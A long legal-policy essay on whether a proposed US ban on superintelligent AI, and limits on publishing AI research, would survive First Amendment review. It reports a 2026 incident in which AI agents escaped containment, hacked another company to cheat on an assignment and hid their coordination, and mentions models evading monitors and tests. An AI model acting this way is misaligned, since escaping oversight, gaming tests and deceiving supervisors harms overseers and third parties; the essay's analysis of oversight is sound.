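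The limit of 10^25 operations is precise, since an engineer can estimate the total before a training run begins. But it measures danger poorly. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* cites an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI employee, that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to develop. Training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Cheaper hardware explains some of the fall, but developers have also learned to build better models with the same number of operations. A fixed limit would therefore stop many harmless projects now and miss a growing number of dangerous ones each year.

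The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but a developer that exceeds it may still train the model. The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. A company challenging the US bill would cite the EU law as proof that a government can use the threshold to choose which models to oversee without stopping work on all of them.

Congress faces a trade-off between exact thresholds, which lawyers can find ways around, and broad language, which also covers harmless work. The essay treats evasion as the greater danger, because even one uncontrollable system would be too many. Strict scrutiny, however, gives Congress reason to prefer exact thresholds. Under *Williams-Yulee*, a legislature may leave part of a problem for later, but no case gives it similar freedom to imprison people for harmless speech.

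### Developers the ban would not reach

A developer would also argue that the bill leaves out too much, starting with AI development in other countries. Leahy and Alfour work for ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They favor a national ban on superintelligence itself, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that hosts it, but they oppose national bans on its "precursors", such as computing power and existing AI systems, because these are valuable in science, business and war and rivals would keep developing them.

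Leahy and Alfour directly criticize a halt to data center construction, which Sanders proposed in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). But the distinction applies equally well to the Sanders–Casar bill. By their reasoning, the ban on superintelligence is good policy, while the ban on listed traits and the pause would weaken the United States without stopping anyone else. A challenger could cite this to show that even people who fear extinction doubt large parts of the bill would help.

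They also warn that American companies would move abroad. Congress could reduce this risk by applying the ban to Americans' work in other countries, but it would have to say so clearly, because courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States. The ban on funding would help, since it could stop American investors from paying for the same project elsewhere.

A national ban could still reduce the global risk by buying time. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If American companies are two years ahead and everyone progresses at the same speed, stopping only the Americans would delay superintelligence by about two years. The delay would be longer if foreign developers depend on American research, and Leahy and Alfour complain that Chinese companies copy American models and that American companies publish key techniques.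 It would be shorter if the engineers who lost their jobs moved to foreign companies. How much the delay reduced the risk would depend on whether anyone used the time to make AI safer or negotiate a wider ban.

The sponsors reply that they do want a wider ban. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and would make it US policy to use tools such as export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an agreement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both expressed support for slowing down if others do too.

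An instruction to seek agreements is weak evidence that the ban will work. Congress cannot make a president reach a treaty, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. There is some hope abroad, however. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain have also sought a ban. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States give China equal access to the world's computer chips if China bans recursive self-improvement. That deal would trade away the export controls that the bill would use, so a government defending the bill might have to present them as bargaining leverage.

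Congress could avoid much of this argument by delaying the restrictions on advanced AI until enough other countries had adopted equivalent rules. Leahy and Alfour recommend international agreements that work this way. The law would then not restrict speech while rivals could still defeat its purpose. But the longer Congress waited, the harder it would be for the government to argue that the danger was too urgent for anything milder than a ban.

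The ban may also not cover work by the US government itself. The sponsors' summary says that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence and mentions no military exemption, but courts presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Unless the bill's definitions clearly cover federal agencies, the Pentagon might be free to build what a company could not. A challenger would argue that this shows the government does not believe such systems are uncontrollable. The government could answer that the military is better at keeping dangerous things secure, but it would then be conceding that security measures can work.

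### What milder laws could do

Members of both parties have proposed many laws that would restrict developers less than the bill would. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Judges would ask which of the alternatives could prevent a loss of control as well as the bill could.

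Voluntary guidance is the weakest alternative. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, would have a federal agency publish standards for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore these standards. The government could easily show that a developer determined to build superintelligence would ignore them.

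Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would establish legal standards for advanced AI products, according to AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The prospect of lawsuits could make companies more careful about accidents they expect to survive. Liability would do less to prevent extinction, since a company can lose no more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue. It could supplement a ban or license but hardly replace one.

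Under mandatory reporting, officials would learn about large training runs and dangerous incidents. Reporting alone would not stop a run, but it could give Congress better evidence on whether a stricter law was necessary.

Testing would do more. Hawley's bill, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would create a federal program for testing advanced systems, including independent assessments and evaluations designed so that developers could not prepare for them. Companies that failed to comply would be barred from deploying their systems and fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill controls deployment, and a system might escape while its developer was still training or testing it, so an adequate testing law would have to apply earlier.

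Monitoring could cover that period. A developer would have to watch its systems during training and internal use and stop them if they misbehaved. But monitoring depends on understanding what a system is doing, and the UK institute's tests suggest this is becoming harder.

The most serious alternative is a license that developers would need before training. Mark and Scher suggest that developers present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, before development begins. They draw on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drugs in stages, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires accident prevention features in reactors. Equivalent measures for AI could keep a system disconnected from outside networks and prevent anyone, including the system itself, from copying its weights elsewhere.

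The government would struggle to dismiss this alternative, because the Sanders–Casar bill would itself introduce charters after the pause. The dispute would then be about the months or years before the department was ready. The government would argue that nobody should license the most advanced AI before experts have written the rules. The developer would ask why an existing agency could not review each project in the meantime.

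A deadline would strengthen the government's answer. If the pause lasts until the department is fully staffed, a president could extend it indefinitely by not appointing people. The Supreme Court has long distrusted open-ended permission systems for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required film censors to decide quickly and to prove in court that a film was unprotected. It later refused to impose those rules on a content-neutral permit system for events in Chicago's parks, so a training license based only on computing power might not have to follow them either. But a court that assumed training was speech would still want to know how long a developer could wait for a decision.

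### If nobody can control such a system

The sponsors' best argument is that these alternatives, whether tests, monitoring or licenses, help only if someone can distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one and stop the dangerous one in time. If nobody can do this for superintelligence, no milder measure will work. The government argued similarly that it could not verify TikTok's promises. Sanders put the argument more simply to reporters, saying it was irresponsible to let companies go further if their leaders admit they are losing control.

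The sponsors gained evidence in 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Because this happened during a safety exercise, a rule that only required checks just before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

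OpenAI said in August that it could no longer rule out that one of its systems had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. According to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, the Financial Times reported shortly afterwards that the company had dismantled the team that decided when a system reached that level. Bilge's alarm is unsurprising, given that the article appeared on ControlAI's blog, but the reported events would worry a neutral judge too.

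This is strong evidence against relying on companies to restrain themselves, but weaker evidence about what the law could force them to do. A licensing law could require a company to keep its testing team, let that team stop projects, and let government inspectors check its work. Under *Ashcroft*, the government would have to compare its ban with a well-designed milder law, and a company's failure to follow its own policy does not show that such a law would fail.

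The Hugging Face incident is also mixed evidence about control. Oversight failed to stop the agents from getting out and breaking into another company, but people later reconstructed what the agents had done and what they had told one another. Learning afterwards is often good enough for ordinary accidents, because engineers can fix the fault. It would not be enough for a system able to prevent people from recovering. The incident therefore makes the sponsors' prediction about superintelligence more plausible without proving that control is impossible.

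Even if a court accepted the prediction, the prediction would justify only part of the bill. It supports the permanent ban on superintelligence, because a system that nobody can control would be unsafe even with a license. It gives much less support to banning every system with a listed trait, because people already use such systems and the resulting incidents, though serious, have been limited. The government would have to explain why better containment and mandatory monitoring would not be enough for those systems.

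The argument also conflicts with the rest of the bill. According to Sanders and Casar, the new agency would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and supervise their removal. Licensing is workable if officials can detect and remove such capabilities, but if they cannot, they will never have a sound basis for ending the pause. The sponsors could resolve this by saying that experts can check today's advanced systems but could not check a superintelligent one. That is reasonable, but they could then defend the pause only as a short delay while the agency prepared.

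The duty to destroy banned systems may also fail narrow tailoring, because a developer could instead hand over the only copy of the weights for storage on a machine that was switched off and disconnected. If a court later struck down the ban, the developer could get the weights back. To justify destruction, the government would have to show that the risk of theft from storage was too great. In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police could not clear a bookstore's shelves before a court had decided that the books were obscene. Judges who treated weights as speech would probably at least require a court ruling before anyone erased them.

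A court could strike down one part of the bill and keep the rest. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an unconstitutional exception from a law on automated phone calls and left the rest in force. A court could likewise remove the ban on listed traits and keep the ban on superintelligence, if it thought Congress would have wanted the second ban to stand alone.

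### One training run under three drafts

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the bill's threshold, mainly to help design medicines. The model might also turn out to be very good at hacking or AI research. The table compares how three differently drafted laws would treat the project.

| Draft | What it restricts | Strongest objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
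| Flat ban on runs above 10^25 operations | The company may not train the model, whatever its purpose. | The model would probably be harmless, and a license might prevent the danger equally well. | Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which run will produce an uncontrollable system. |
| Pause until a regulator approves a safety case | The company may start once it shows that it can contain the model. | Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable system is safe, so the pause could become a permanent ban. | Congress can set deadlines, require reasons for a refusal and ask for less proof from less capable models. |
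| Ban limited to tested dangerous capabilities | The company may train the model but must stop if it crosses a set threshold, such as copying itself to outside computers without help. | The model might become dangerous between tests or hide its abilities during them. | Inspectors can test it often during training, keep it disconnected and set thresholds well below the level they fear. |

The flat ban is the easiest to enforce but needs the most evidence, because the government would have to show that neither of the other drafts would work about as well. The ban would also stop the medical project even if every test showed the model was harmless.

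The ban on tested capabilities fits the aim best. Most projects could continue, and the government could explain what was wrong with the ones it stopped. But it depends heavily on tests that the 2026 evidence casts doubt on. If models can recognize tests and produce misleading results, a ban that relies on tests may protect people less than one that does not. Under strict scrutiny, a less effective alternative does not defeat a law.

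The draft that requires a safety case is probably the strongest compromise. Like a flat ban, it applies before training begins, but it lets a company go ahead if it can meet the standard. Congress could combine it with capability tests by requiring a full safety case only for projects likely to approach a dangerous threshold. The medical company might then get permission quickly if smaller versions of its model had shown no sign of the relevant abilities. The government would still have to explain how it chose the thresholds, but it would not have to claim that every large model threatens humanity.

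Casar's skinny bill could be narrower. AI already helps engineers write the code for new models, so a ban on any AI that improves AI would repeat the original bill's mistake. A better draft might bar a system from designing, training and deploying its successor without a person approving each step. Schlangen notes that "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the current bill, which never defines it, so Casar would have to write a definition.

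## A ban on publishing: from the hydrogen bomb article to AI research

A limit on computing power would leave researchers free to publish better training methods, which would gradually make the limit useless. Some supporters of a training ban therefore want to restrict research as well. The government would find such a law much harder to defend because it would forbid people to share what they know. If the law stopped them before they published, it would be a prior restraint, which American judges have almost never allowed against the press. A federal judge did allow one in 1979, against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, because he thought that wrongly permitting publication could lead to annihilation.

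### Why a computing limit leads to limits on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. It also proposes restricting research that contributes to the most advanced AI, because a training ban alone might not be enough. It cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a model trained at the bill's threshold would be as capable as one that needs about 240 times as many operations today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress.

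Congress could respond by lowering the threshold each year, which would not restrict any papers. But to keep blocking the same capabilities, it would have to lower the threshold by a factor of more than 2,000 within seven years. According to the proposal, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous systems, and governments might be unable to monitor those computers and should not want to. This is a reasonable argument for restricting research eventually, but a researcher challenging the restriction would ask why Congress had not first lowered the threshold and left papers alone until that stopped working.

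The proposal acknowledges that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The restriction is meant to do little damage outside AI but is expected to be "somewhat broad within AI", and a court applying strict scrutiny would object to that breadth.

### The rule against prior restraints

In 1927, a Minneapolis newspaper called The Saturday Press accused the police chief and other officials of protecting or ignoring gangsters. Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge permanently barred the owners from publishing any such newspaper. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of press freedom is to prevent restraints before publication, and that the proper remedy for libel is to sue or prosecute the newspaper afterwards.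 Minnesota's courts had defended the law partly on the ground that libel prosecutions did little to suppress scandal, but Hughes was not persuaded.

He recognized a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops.

Forty years later, the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 6–3 in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). Its unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden", and the six justices in the majority disagreed about what would have met it. Justice William Brennan complained that the government's whole case rested on what publication "could", "might" or "may" do. He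 wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea.

Justice Potter Stewart thought the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosing them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Only Justice Byron White joined his opinion, but the newspapers would have lost without their two votes. Later courts have often treated Stewart's words as the test.

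That test is harder to pass than strict scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government could argue that even a one-in-ten chance of extinction gives it a compelling interest. But a one-in-ten chance does not mean that damage will "surely" result from a paper, and if someone used the paper to build a dangerous system two years later, the damage would hardly be immediate. Strict scrutiny also lets the government reject a milder measure that would work less well, whereas courts applying *Near* prefer punishment after publication even when it would work less well than a ban.

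Congress could try to avoid the stricter test by making publication a crime without requiring prior approval. White wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions for publishing certain military secrets, even on facts too weak to justify an injunction. But a law against papers on a particular subject would still face strict scrutiny, and Virginia lost *Landmark* even though it punished the newspaper only after publication. A criminal law might deter most researchers, but if one published a method anyway, imprisoning that researcher would not make it secret again.

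### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland was a freelance journalist who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never held a security clearance. Over six months, he worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb by visiting weapons facilities with the government's permission and interviewing employees. The Progressive, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish his article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland and his editors believed that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons without making anyone safer.

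In February 1979, the editors sent a copy of the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued on March 8.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law treats it as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. The Act forbids anyone to disclose it with "reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

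In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren relied on affidavits, which are sworn written statements, so neither side could cross-examine the other's experts. The physicist Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, stated for the government that the article described the essential design of the hydrogen bomb. He did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew this design. The Secretary of State said publication would help more countries acquire hydrogen bombs and "irreparably impair" national security. The Secretary of Defense also expected publication to substantially increase the risk that the weapons would spread.

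The magazine had experts too. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, said that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at another government laboratory, also disputed the government's claims. Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only add to the opinions he already had.

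### Two possible mistakes

Warren granted the injunction. He doubted that the article was a "do-it yourself" guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country from pursuing ideas that would not work. To show how a missing idea can hold people back, he described French physicists who overlooked an elementary fact about chain reactions in the late 1930s. Nobody noticed the oversight for about a year. The magazine argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren answered that a delay could still be critical, as Germany's delay in building its V-1 and V-2 weapons had been in the Second World War.

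He then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, but people can later repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. Wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would make the right to publish worthless. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

A government lawyer defending limits on AI research would quote this passage at length, because no Supreme Court majority has adopted this kind of argument from irreversibility. But Warren compared how bad the mistakes would be without estimating how likely each was, so he did not even apply the discount for improbability in Learned Hand's formula. The passage also uses "could", one of the words Brennan had objected to in 1971.

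Warren found that the damage would be direct and immediate, but he meant that other countries would be able to build the bomb sooner. They might take years to build one and might never use it. A lawyer could likewise argue that a paper on a better training method brings superintelligence closer the day it appears. If that counts as immediate damage, the requirement of immediacy no longer rules out much.

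Warren's attempt to distinguish the Pentagon Papers case is only partly convincing. He thought the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment in 1971, but Justice White voted for the newspapers even though he was confident that disclosure would do "substantial damage to public interests". Warren's stronger point was that the Atomic Energy Act authorized an injunction, because White had objected that no statute did so in the Pentagon Papers case.

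Warren also reasoned that the public could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a bomb. This is less true of AI, because researchers often need to understand how a company trained a model to judge whether the model is dangerous or whether the company's safety claims are true.

### How the secret got out

The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two government reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Both contained detailed information about hydrogen bombs, and the government said it had declassified them by mistake. Warren ruled in June that such a mistake did not put the information in the public domain, and he kept the injunction in place.

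The lawsuit also revealed information. Scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to a senator that the government had effectively confirmed that Morland's design was correct, which nobody could have learned from public sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper, The Daily Californian, published it.

Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to another senator and included his own bomb design. He had not seen Morland's. The government got an order to stop The Daily Californian from printing Hansen's letter, but on September 16 a different newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, published it. The government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November issue.

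India was the next country to claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb, in 1998. This suggests that Warren may have overestimated how much the missing ideas were holding other countries back, though it does not prove that the article helped nobody.

### What one district court ruling is worth

No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. The entry for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the appeal was dismissed. A district court ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district, and this one was preliminary. Other judges may still find the opinion persuasive, so Parker (2009) is right only in a weak sense to write, in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, that it "continues to provide precedent" for classification disputes.

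A judge might be persuaded by the concern for irreversible mistakes in *United States v. Progressive*, but the way the case ended would weaken it as a precedent. In *Nebraska Press*, the Supreme Court asked whether a ban on reporting would work. Judge Warren's injunction in *Progressive* failed to keep the secret. The government had sued one magazine, and within six months a hobbyist had worked out much of the secret and a newspaper had printed it.

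The case also left the Atomic Energy Act in force, so nuclear weapon designs are still "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they are created. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress may classify information that private citizens develop without using government secrets.

### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying AI research, but conclude that enforcing such a system could lead to "classic" prior restraints. In their view, labeling research as secret becomes a restraint only when the government enforces the label, for example by asking a court to stop a researcher from publishing. They expect judges to apply Stewart's standard and require hard evidence, and they find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. A challenger could argue that these concessions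 are more credible because Mark and Scher favor regulating AI.

Mark and Scher are right about the precedent, despite the apparent exception of the hydrogen bomb case. Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb could do because the United States had been testing them since the 1950s. He had to predict only that the article would help another country build one and that someone might use it. In an AI case, the judge would also have to predict what the finished system would do. Mark and Scher wrote before the incidents of 2026, but even with that evidence, a judge would want to know how a particular paper would make a system uncontrollable.

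Mark and Scher also think that existing law gives no agency the power to classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could reshape a major part of the economy. A new statute would satisfy that requirement. It would also help the ban against a free speech challenge, since both White and Warren gave weight to whether Congress had authorized the restraint. Congress would have to investigate first and explain which information was dangerous. It could copy the Atomic Energy Act's procedure for declassifying information once it no longer poses an undue risk.

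If the statute required researchers to get a license before publishing, it would need further safeguards. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down export rules that required a license to put encryption code online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written such code and wanted to discuss it with other academics. The panel treated the rules as a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and courts could not review their decisions. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding either, but its reasoning fits AI papers closely because many of them come with code.

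Congress could avoid some of these problems by paying for sensitive research and making secrecy a condition of the job. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. Someone who joins a secret government laboratory voluntarily accepts similar terms. But those terms would not bind researchers who never join, and they are the ones a ban would be meant to stop.

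### Fitting the ban to dangerous papers

The transformer shows how hard it would be to pick out the dangerous papers. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 in a paper that mainly tested it on translating English into German and French. A censor looking for work on superintelligence would have had no obvious reason to stop the paper. Being cautious enough to stop it would have meant stopping much other work on translation too, and biologists would have lost a tool they now use to study proteins.

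Safety research has the same problem. A paper explaining how models hide their reasoning from a monitor could help engineers build a better monitor, or help someone train a model that evades it. A ban that covered safety research might suppress the findings most likely to prevent a disaster, but if Congress exempted it, researchers could describe almost any advance as a contribution to safety, often sincerely.

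Secrecy may also gain little time. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the training method secret. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that produced comparable results, along with the model's weights. A ban on American papers would not have stopped DeepSeek. The government could reply, as Warren did, that even a short delay can matter, but it would have to explain how the four months would be used. They might be valuable if inspectors were about to install monitoring equipment in data centers.

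Both sides could use the fact that published work cannot be recalled. The government could argue that the damage is irreparable and that punishment afterwards comes too late. A challenger would point out that the methods behind today's models are already public, so the ban could keep only further improvements secret. The government may also not learn of a paper until it is online. White similarly observed in 1971 that publication normally happens before the government has a chance to prevent it.

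Officials could avoid acting too late by requiring every AI researcher to submit papers before publication, but this would delay thousands of harmless papers to find a few dangerous ones.

### Three possible targets

Congress could ban publishing any research that makes AI more capable, ban publishing only a short list of methods, or allow all papers but restrict the release of model weights. The table compares these three options.

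| Target | How publication could lead to harm | Main problem in court | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capability research | Many papers together speed up AI development. | The ban covers a whole science, and no single paper does much damage. | Very low |
| A short list of methods | Developers use a method to evade a computing limit or defeat a monitor. | Officials must define a dangerous method before anyone has found it. | Low, unless there is strong evidence about a specific method |
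| Weights of models that fail safety tests | Anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can shut down every copy. | Similar models may already be available, and the danger may fall short of extinction. | The best of the three |

A general ban on publishing capability research would almost certainly fail. Hughes would have let the government suppress a troopship's sailing date, but this ban would be more like suppressing every book on shipbuilding. Stewart's test requires direct damage from the particular publication the government wants to stop, and the ban would serve the government's aim only because thousands of papers together bring superintelligence closer.

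A short list fits the aim better but is hard to write. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest that governments "identify and ban specific lines of algorithmic research". They rate the idea as only moderately ready, which on their scale means it would take significant effort to implement. Most of the methods that officials can already name are public, and the discovery that worries them most may be one that nobody has thought of. Congress could instead describe a category, such as any method that cuts the computation needed to train a general-purpose model by more than half. But researchers might not know whether a method fell into the category until they finished their experiments, and the category would include methods that mainly save electricity.

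The government would have a stronger case for banning a paper that lists ways to defeat a specific safeguard. Suppose Congress required monitoring devices on AI chips, and someone wrote step-by-step instructions for disabling them without detection. The government could show what the instructions did, test whether they worked, and explain why a fix would take months. The instructions would also resemble those for evading taxes or making illegal drugs, which courts have been more willing to let the government restrict. This is probably the only kind of AI paper that a judge might find, on today's evidence, would cause direct and immediate damage. But a law limited to such papers would do little to slow AI research in general.

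Restricting the release of weights has the best chance because the government can test the model before anyone releases it. If testers found that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or could copy itself to other computers and resist removal, the government would have evidence about what it wanted to restrict, rather than a guess about what a future engineer might do with an idea. Other people are also less likely to produce the same weights independently, because even someone who knows the method has to pay for a training run. Someone who downloads the weights gets a finished system.

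The restriction would also leave more speech alone, since researchers could still publish the method, criticize the model and argue that the tests were wrong. Outside scientists could study the model through what Barnett and colleagues call structured access, in which the developer gives a limited set of users controlled access. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated both structured access and limits on open release as ready to use. They considered models that resist retraining for dangerous purposes much less ready, so the government could have argued then that this milder alternative did not yet exist. The government would need to update that evidence before a trial.

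The precedents are better too. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did. The same reasoning would extend to weights. According to Lawfare, SB 1047 would have restricted their open release only when a developer could not rule out the bill's listed hazards. A court that treated weights as fully protected speech would be less lenient, but it should still prefer that kind of condition to a ban on every large model.

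Congress should also exempt any model that is no more dangerous than those already available. Otherwise a developer could repeat the magazine's 1979 argument with better evidence, by downloading an equivalent foreign model in court.

Even a well-drafted limit on releasing weights would only partly serve the aim of preventing extinction. It would help most against people who misuse a model, such as terrorists seeking a biological weapon. It would also preserve the ability to shut a system down, since a developer can switch off its own copies but not those on thousands of other people's computers. But a system could escape from its developer before any release, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The government would still need rules on training and internal use to prevent that.
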